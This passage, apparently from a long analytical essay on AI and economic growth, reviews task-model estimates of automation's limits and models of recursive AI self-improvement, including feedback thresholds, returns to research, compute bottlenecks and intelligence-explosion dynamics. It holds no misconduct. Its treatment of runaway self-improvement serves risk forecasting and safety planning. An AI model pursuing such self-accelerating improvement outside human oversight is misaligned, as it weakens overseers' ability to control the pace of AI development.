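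Investment also takes time to become working capital. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay by treating investment as an average of past saving, with recent saving counting most, and conclude that the effect is small enough to ignore. Their calculation appears to invert output per dollar of capital, using two-thirds where their earlier figures imply 1.5. If the correct figure is 1.5 and the saving rate is 20%, a typical delay of three years cuts growth from 30% to 19%, well below their definition of explosive growth. Growth would return to 30% if the saving rate rose to 38% or the cost of an AI worker fell to about $6,000. At the rate they expect computing to get cheaper, the cost would fall that far in a little over three years, so construction delays on their own would postpone explosive growth only briefly.

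## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

In the task model, growth jumps only when machines take over nearly all the work, which could take a very long time. Until then, unautomated tasks, which economists call weak links, hold growth back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies, because economists see them as a serious constraint on growth.

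Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who helped apply the task model to AI, gives an example from his own profession in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives. Today's desktop computers are nearly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s and can invert matrices almost instantly. Economists are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

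### The ceiling on output

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who is also at Stanford, calculate how much an economy could gain from perfectly automating some of its tasks. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published the paper in November.

Suppose output comes from two groups of tasks, X and Z, and σ between them is below one. If r stands for (1 − σ)/σ, which is then positive, the production function is

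Y^(−r) = aX^(−r) + bZ^(−r)

where a and b are constants. If firms compete, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of income. So if the X tasks earn a share s, the Z term equals (1 − s) × Y^(−r). When the X tasks become infinitely productive, their term falls to zero and only the Z term remains:

new Y^(−r) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−r)

Raising both sides to the power −1/r gives the ceiling:

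new Y / old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the rise in output for three values of s. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

| Income share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.3, and freed workers and machines move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 95% | 38% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% | 169% |

These are one-off gains, not yearly growth rates. A gain of 35% spread over ten years would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all the cognitive work that people do at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19%.

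The formula understates the ceiling because it holds every other input fixed. In the last column, programmers and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people and machines already there. That is too optimistic, since few programmers could quickly learn to rewire a house, but some of this movement would happen over decades. A richer economy could also build more machines for the other tasks.

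### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

In their model, the cost of a machine falls gradually and a firm switches to it as soon as it costs no more than a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. TFP growth is therefore

baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

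The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general progress that helps every task equally.

Statistical agencies do not record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By the estimates in their preliminary March 2026 draft, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

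Labour productivity, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. But when machines take over some tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer, and this alone raises their productivity by 1.7%/(1 − σ), or 2.4% a year. Without this effect, it would have fallen by about 0.1% a year. Almost all TFP growth must then have come from machines, which improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

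| Sector | TFP growth a year | Remaining tasks automated each year | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
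| Retail, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last column covers a scenario in which machines kept improving but firms gave them no new tasks after the first year shown. Private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate raises the baseline for private business to 1.1% and cuts the machines' lead to 0.1 points, so automation would explain almost none of the growth. ChatGPT may well have overestimated the rate, because its instructions allowed only tasks that already existed in 1950, which leaves out newer work that people do, such as repairing computers. The estimates have also changed between versions. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future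 AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

### The simulated growth paths

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, output rises and research gets more money. Ideas also become harder to find, so 1% more research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of a percent. They assume that each year people get 0.5% better at their tasks, population grows by 1%, investment takes 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out.

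They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow case, machines improve at the rate they have in private business. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
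| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through research and investment, when total output rises by 1%. If Φ is above one, each round of growth sets off a larger one and growth explodes. If Φ is below one, growth settles at Φ × population growth/(1 − Φ). In the slow case, that rate is 19% a year, just under Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, but the economy takes a very long time to reach it.

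The slow case is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Its Φ is calculated on the assumption that capital's share of income settles at about 36%. If the share settled at 38%, Φ would be slightly above one and growth would eventually explode. The simulation is therefore much better evidence that an acceleration would start slowly than that it would stop.

Whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks matters even more in the long run. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, whereas it explodes if machines can do everything. Yet in the slow case, the two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years.

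American growth is already behind the fast case, which puts it at 4.2% in 2020 and rising from there. The fast case now forecasts 13% growth in 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March draft, according to Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor thinks 13% is too low and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes.

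### Jones's two scenarios

In his journal article, Jones describes two futures for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI first speeds up programming, then does AI research, then supplies millions of virtual scientists who help design robots for physical work. Growth might then exceed 10% a year. He points out that the early steps are already visible and none of the later ones looks impossible.

In the other scenario, AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed daily life while American income per head kept growing by about 2% a year. Jones suggests that growth would have slowed without such inventions, because ideas get harder to find. AI could likewise have very large effects and only keep growth at its current rate. It could also spread slowly, as electricity did. Factories took decades to rearrange production around small electric motors, which they had to do before they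 got the full benefit of electricity.

Jones expects unautomated tasks to delay the gains from automation for decades, but thinks growth could exceed 5% a year once machines have taken over nearly all tasks.

The AI company Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the article was already in proofs. On 30 June 2026 he went on leave from Stanford and the NBER to become a paid employee of Anthropic. The argument predates the job, although the NBER version of his paper with Tonetti came out after he started.

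### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made a simpler calculation in 2024, which covers only the next ten years. He multiplied four numbers to get AI's total effect on TFP. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
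|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |
| TFP gain a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | About 10 |

The tenfold gap arises because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each of the four inputs, and the differences multiply. The largest difference is in the share of tasks that AI could affect. With Acemoglu's value of 20% for that share, their estimated gain would fall from 6.8% to 2.3%.

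The second input is probably the least stable, because firms will find AI worth using for more tasks as it gets cheaper or more reliable. An estimate based on 2024 prices therefore soon becomes too low. Anton Korinek, Jones and three co-authors use a similar formula in scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026. TFP gains by 2030 range from 0.7% in the modest scenario to 13.4% in the extreme one, or from 0.12 to 2.1 percentage points a year.

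Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks AI will affect few tasks and save only a moderate amount on each, not because of weak links. If AI halved the cost of tasks that earn 20% of income, his method would give a gain of 10%, which is more than the 7.8% from the task model with σ at 0.3. His formula also has no term for AI's effect on research or for new products, so it is of little use for predicting growth beyond the decade it covers.

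### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and now Jones's employer, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote him in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) and argue that this is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively and that standard growth models allow double-digit growth. Their objection is that five assumptions must all hold:

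1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second assumption concerns the Baumol effect. People may spend their gains on care, land or anything else that machines cannot fully supply. The third, built into most growth models, is that whatever people save goes into new machines. But a firm that doubts it will find customers may not build a factory.

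Weak links make the fourth assumption more important, because damage to one task can spread through the whole economy. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68% at first. The loss depends heavily on σ. The formula gives 68% when σ is 0.2 but 39% when σ is 0.3. A single attack would reduce output only until people repaired the damage, so holding growth down for years would take repeated attacks.

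Moll and Imas are right that several assumptions must hold at once, but the list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. The assumptions are not independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. If each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the 17% that independence would imply. The fifth assumption may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth could reach 30% with constant technology.

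More usefully, Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6%. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline than 10%, and have bet against growth of 15%. Growth of 4–5% would still be more than twice the American norm and far above what Acemoglu's estimate implies.

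### Does the model fit the past?

The weak-links model fits American data better than Nordhaus's supply-side model does. Computers' share of income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, as a σ below one implies. Capital's overall share can stay stable for decades, because automating new tasks raises it while improving the machines that do already automated tasks lowers it.

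Some of this fit arises because Jones and Tonetti chose two of the model's parameters to match capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023. They also needed an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year to match past growth. In the simulations this drag slowly fades to zero, which could account for much of the slow case's rise in growth from 2.0% to 2.5%. The model also does not explain why software's share of capital rose while computers' share fell.

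Models in which growth jumps late use the same task structure, so they fit the past about equally well. The two sides disagree about how easily people can replace scarce goods and how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### New goods and the value of σ

Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of σ for capital and labour set an upper limit on σ between tasks, because they capture both ways firms can respond to higher wages: using fewer workers in existing tasks and automating new ones. The estimates they cite range from 0.3, the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues, to 0.7. The ceiling on the output gain from perfectly automating all cognitive work is 19% with σ at 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and about 158% at 0.7.

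The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed. A farmer who replaces an ox and plough with a satellite-guided tractor is doing an old task in a new way. Adding a new task to the model could even reduce output, because every task is essential. In reality, nobody has to buy a new product, and it can replace old ones. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new varieties of goods, but left it for future research.

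If AI can do every step in making some products, instead of a few steps in making each, the relevant σ is the one between products. Nordhaus estimates it at about 0.8 for categories of American consumption since 1929. With that value, perfectly automating goods worth 20% of income multiplies output by 2.4, and automating goods worth 50% multiplies it by 16. For 1990–2013 he estimates about 1.2, which would mean output has no ceiling. But both estimates come from ordinary price changes, and people may have little use for a thousand times more of anything. The low ceilings are most convincing where AI does only part of the work on each product.

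### How long weak links last

Some weak links have lasted longer than experts expected. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a robot-car race in 2005. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Other tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or playing professional sport, may need people for even longer.

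These examples mostly reflect what people could achieve without much help from AI. Scarce tasks also earn high returns, which gives companies a reason to direct research at them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, researchers cannot concentrate on these bottlenecks because each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. If AI made research on bottlenecks much cheaper, they could disappear faster than in either of the model's simulations.

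Their equations show how much faster that would have to be. If capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person is roughly 0.5% plus the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.3:

| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year | Growth a year | Years until people do 5% of tasks, down from 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.9% | 79 |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 6.5% | 32 |
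| 10% | 14.8% | 13 |
| 20% | 29.1% | 7 |

The first growth rate is higher than the actual 2% mainly because it leaves out the unexplained drag. Growth of 10% a year would require machines to take over about 6.7% of the tasks people still do each year, four times the rate in private business since 1950. For 30% growth, the whole economy would have to automate about five times as fast as the computer industry, which automated fastest of the six sectors that Jones and Tonetti measured.

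## The case that AI speeds up its own improvement

How fast machines take over the remaining tasks depends partly on how fast AI improves. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind's safety researchers plan for this possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls a runaway loop plausible on the basis of economic growth models. The loop can also fade out, so those models support only a conditional claim.

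### The research equation applied to algorithms

Charles Jones published the standard equation for research in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. They let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. In Jones's equation, the yearly improvement is

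dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays constant, the path depends only on β:

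| β | Growth rate once A has doubled | Growth rate once A has doubled five times | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of the original | 18% | Fades |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Holds steady |
| −0.2 | 115% | 200% | Accelerates |

Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors find that β is well above zero, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. The same seems to be true of algorithms, so Good's intelligence explosion does not follow automatically.

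### When better AI does more of the research

Cunningham and colleagues then add a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They ask when this loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

Suppose A rises by 1%. AI capability rises by c%. If each 1% of capability adds r% to research effort, effort rises by r × c%, and the yearly flow of improvements rises by λ × r × c%. The higher level of A also changes the flow directly, by (1 − β)%. The growth rate of A increases only if the flow rises by more than the 1% that A itself did:

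(1 − β) + λ × r × c > 1

Moving β to the other side and dividing by it gives the condition

(λ/β) × r × c > 1

The term λ/β is the return to research, or the percentage by which technology eventually grows for each 1% increase in research effort. The other two terms measure how much research effort responds to AI capability and how much capability responds to better algorithms. The product of the three terms can exceed one even if AI does only part of the research, and full automation would not guarantee that it does.

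### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

When A grows at a steady rate, rising research effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have improved threefold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories and computing power for experiments have also grown roughly threefold a year, so they set the return at 1.

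The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability as a single score that combines results from many tests. Across models, a doubling of training compute is associated with an increase of about 4.5 points. If better algorithms help as much as extra computing power, c is 6.5 on a scale where one index point is one unit of log capability. Changing the scale would not affect the result, because r and c would change in opposite directions.

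The condition then becomes 1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r must exceed 0.15. One more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured r directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have multiplied productivity by more than nine.

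The estimate is below the threshold, but reasonable changes to a single input can move the product a long way in either direction:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Product (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
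| AI doubles researchers' speed instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Researchers' work is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% | 1.13 |

The tenfold rate is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of training, and the 1.5-fold rate is an estimate for the first stage of training small models. The next two rows correct for likely exaggeration. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Making researchers faster also does not give them more chips for their experiments.

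The last row is the hardest to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues expect r to rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So an average of r over 16 points could be well below its current value. Their calculation suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration before 2026 is unlikely, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

Spending data give another way to estimate r. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, r equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one index point, measured as the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth the same. A 2023 study implies that this value is roughly 15–30%. To reach the threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if the value is 30%, and practically all of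 it if the value is 15%. The laboratories do not publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) study the case in which AI already does all AI research. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so r × c is one, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above one. While people still do much of the work, the return would have to be higher, about 1.8 if r × c is 0.56 as in the calculation above.

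Eth and Davidson put the return at between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it for computer vision in 2025, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had estimated it for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) covered both language models and vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with a new estimate:

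| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

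Most of the central estimates are above one, which favours Eth and Davidson, but most of the ranges extend below it. Several of the studies also share authors and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The estimated return to research effort depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency, at a continuous rate of 92% a year, by the growth of laboratory staff, at 86%, which gives a return of 1.07. If computing power for experiments is included, effort has grown by about 115% a year and the return falls to 0.80. In that case, more of the past progress came from chips, and an AI workforce with no extra chips would achieve less than the staff-only estimate implies.

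### Whether computing power for experiments runs short

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They produced the two conflicting estimates of σ mentioned earlier, which were 2.58 for all research computing and about zero for experiments near full size.

In the formula for weak links, the effect of adding AI researchers depends heavily on σ. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research costs, roughly its share in one study of the cost of developing leading models, unlimited AI researchers would give research effort a one-time increase of 50% with σ at 0.5, but only 19% with σ at 0.3. They would hardly help with σ near zero, while with σ at 2.58 the increase would have no upper limit.

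The right figure depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that works in a small model usually works in a large one, AI researchers could test many ideas with little computing. If they have to test ideas near full size, experiments need more computing with each new generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Laboratories clearly value experiments, but the estimate does not show whether clever researchers could manage with fewer.

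Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Either would be more informative than Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations.

Training could also become a bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly in very large training runs accounted for a factor of 2,700, and only a gain of about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If training runs stopped growing, better algorithms might add much less. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because runs were getting larger, and that a fixed supply of chips would give researchers a reason to look for other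 methods.

A July 2026 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives some support to the sceptics. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, and newer agents might do much better.

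### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most of these models measure research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative is a task model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with no more AI researchers to do them. Acceleration therefore requires both of the following to exceed one:

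efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. The return comes to 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, efficiency improved fast enough in 56%, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs.

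The efficiency figure depends heavily on which estimates are used. Half its weight comes from an estimate of how fast the price of using openly available models fell, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, while another of the four, which counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, would give about 0.1. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

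The capability figure depends on a bold extrapolation, although it looks safer. Tadepalli combines the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Only 15 tasks longer than four hours determine the crucial part of that distribution, and METR chose them to test AI, not to represent research work. Taken literally, the baseline implies that people's share of research tasks shrinks by about 92% a year once AI can handle four-hour tasks. Laboratories would then need people for very little research within two or three years. If automation spreads much more slowly, at the rate at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the capability return is still about 1.4.

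Tadepalli's near-even result is compatible with the negative result from Cunningham and colleagues because the two apply to different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI has helped research so far, while Tadepalli's condition describes where growth is heading as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later, if growth in staff and computing power keeps research advancing in the meantime.

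### Loops through hardware and revenue

Better AI could also lead to better chips and earn money to buy more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (NBER Working Paper 35155), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) work out when several linked loops make growth accelerate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their method puts the strength of every link into a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above one.

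In a made-up example, a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the flow of further improvements in the same technology by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Either loop would fade by itself, because 0.7 is below one. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, each flow rises by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined a hardware loop in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of chip research and the time it takes to build factories.

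In the revenue loop, more capable AI raises output or sales, and the extra money pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable without any new discovery. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this loop to that of the research loop. With the research loop at 0.56, the rest would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If we count only the extra training compute, each index point would have to raise the money available for investment by about 7%.

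The whole economy grows far less than 7% per point. At that rate, the 16 points since early 2025 would have nearly tripled GDP. Such growth is much more plausible for an AI company, since revenue at these companies has roughly tripled each year, although not all of that growth came from better models. A single company can also buy more chips without greatly raising their price. The whole industry can't do so for long, and eventually its spending can grow no faster than the economy that pays for it.

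These loops are also slower than the one through software because they depend on chip factories and on electricity for data centres. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Tadepalli therefore holds computing power constant, which is reasonable for an explosion lasting months but could understate growth over a decade.

### What kind of explosion is possible

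In the research equation, any acceleration with constant exponents is hyperbolic, so A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result comes mostly from the mathematical form of the equation. For example, if the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A × log A, growth is faster than exponential but A stays finite at every date.

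His stronger argument concerns how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Differential equations treat feedback as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next. If every generation takes a year, only ten improvements fit into ten years, so capability is still finite at the end, however large each improvement is. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit before it, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as in Solomonoff's example.

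Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily short. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI takes over from people, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times cannot get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. He thinks this would still be dangerous. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

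*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar speed limit with a different model. Its threshold is based on the ratio of the strength of feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. At a ratio of 1.5, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most 50% per development cycle, however much money or computing power a laboratory adds.

Burtsev also explains why fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. In his model, adding researchers and chips speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally, so progress can be rapid whether or not the loop has passed the threshold for sustaining itself. A laboratory just past the threshold might see almost no acceleration at first. Several laboratories could cross it together when none would alone, because each benefits from the others' discoveries.

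Measuring the product of the three terms would also not settle whether growth reaches infinity. Ord points out that this depends on the whole future path, so a value above one today is only limited evidence. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that a spurt of growth can be temporary. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. AI might also improve one part of training very quickly until another part, which it cannot improve, accounts for nearly all the cost.

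### How AI research could accelerate while GDP does not

The research loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. It is easier to train AI to do work that computers can check, such as speeding up a program or proving a theorem, than work that is much harder to score, such as negotiating or managing a building site.

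Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 50% a year, and that each 1% of growth raises broad capability by 0.4%. Broad capability then grows by about 20% a year. Later, AI research speeds up and efficiency grows by 100% a year, but most of the gains help only with coding and mathematics, so each 1% raises broad capability by just 0.1%. Broad capability now grows by about 10% a year, half the earlier rate, even though algorithms are improving twice as fast.

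Even a rise in broad capability would not raise GDP in proportion, because of the weak links in the wider economy. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time with little effect on economic growth. The acceleration would still have some effect, since software is a large industry and better computational chemistry might lead to new materials.

Narrow progress could also broaden suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to improve its test scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and to keep learning on the job. Such a system could learn to do work for which little training data exists, and the gap between AI research and the rest of the economy could then close much faster than it opened.

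## Whether AI progress has accelerated, and why

If AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, AI progress should be getting faster. Public measures of progress have risen faster since about 2024, but at a roughly steady rate. In November 2026, METR concluded that one leading company, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. More chips or a new training method can also cause a speed-up, and a speed-up from either may not continue.

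### The price of computing

Cheaper hardware is an unlikely cause of any acceleration, because hardware prices seem to be falling more slowly than they used to. Nordhaus estimated that the price of a calculation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, which means it halved every 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 forecast has the price halving only every 2.5 years, a fall of 24% a year. Over a decade, the first rate makes a calculation about 1,900 times cheaper, and the second only 16 times.

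The shortage of memory chips in 2026 raised costs. If memory accounts for a quarter of a server's cost and memory prices double, the server costs 25% more, which cancels about ten months of progress when costs fall 24% a year. Rents can rise even for old chips, because cloud companies charge more when machines are scarce.

Many AI users pay by the token, a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. Better algorithms lower this price even if chips cost the same, because a newer, smaller model can match an older, larger one. One estimate that Tadepalli uses, for openly available models, implies that software improvements alone cut the price of using a model by a factor of about three each year.

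The cost of a completed task can fall much less than the price of tokens. Suppose an AI agent uses $12.50 of tokens on each attempt at a day's programming and succeeds half the time, and a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt. A completed task then costs $145 on average. Cutting the token price by three-quarters would lower this only to about $126, whereas an agent that always succeeded would halve it to $72.50.

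METR's expenditure horizon estimates when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder, a technology news site, says it is a good guide to what AI can do alone but a poor one to how much AI speeds up human researchers.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

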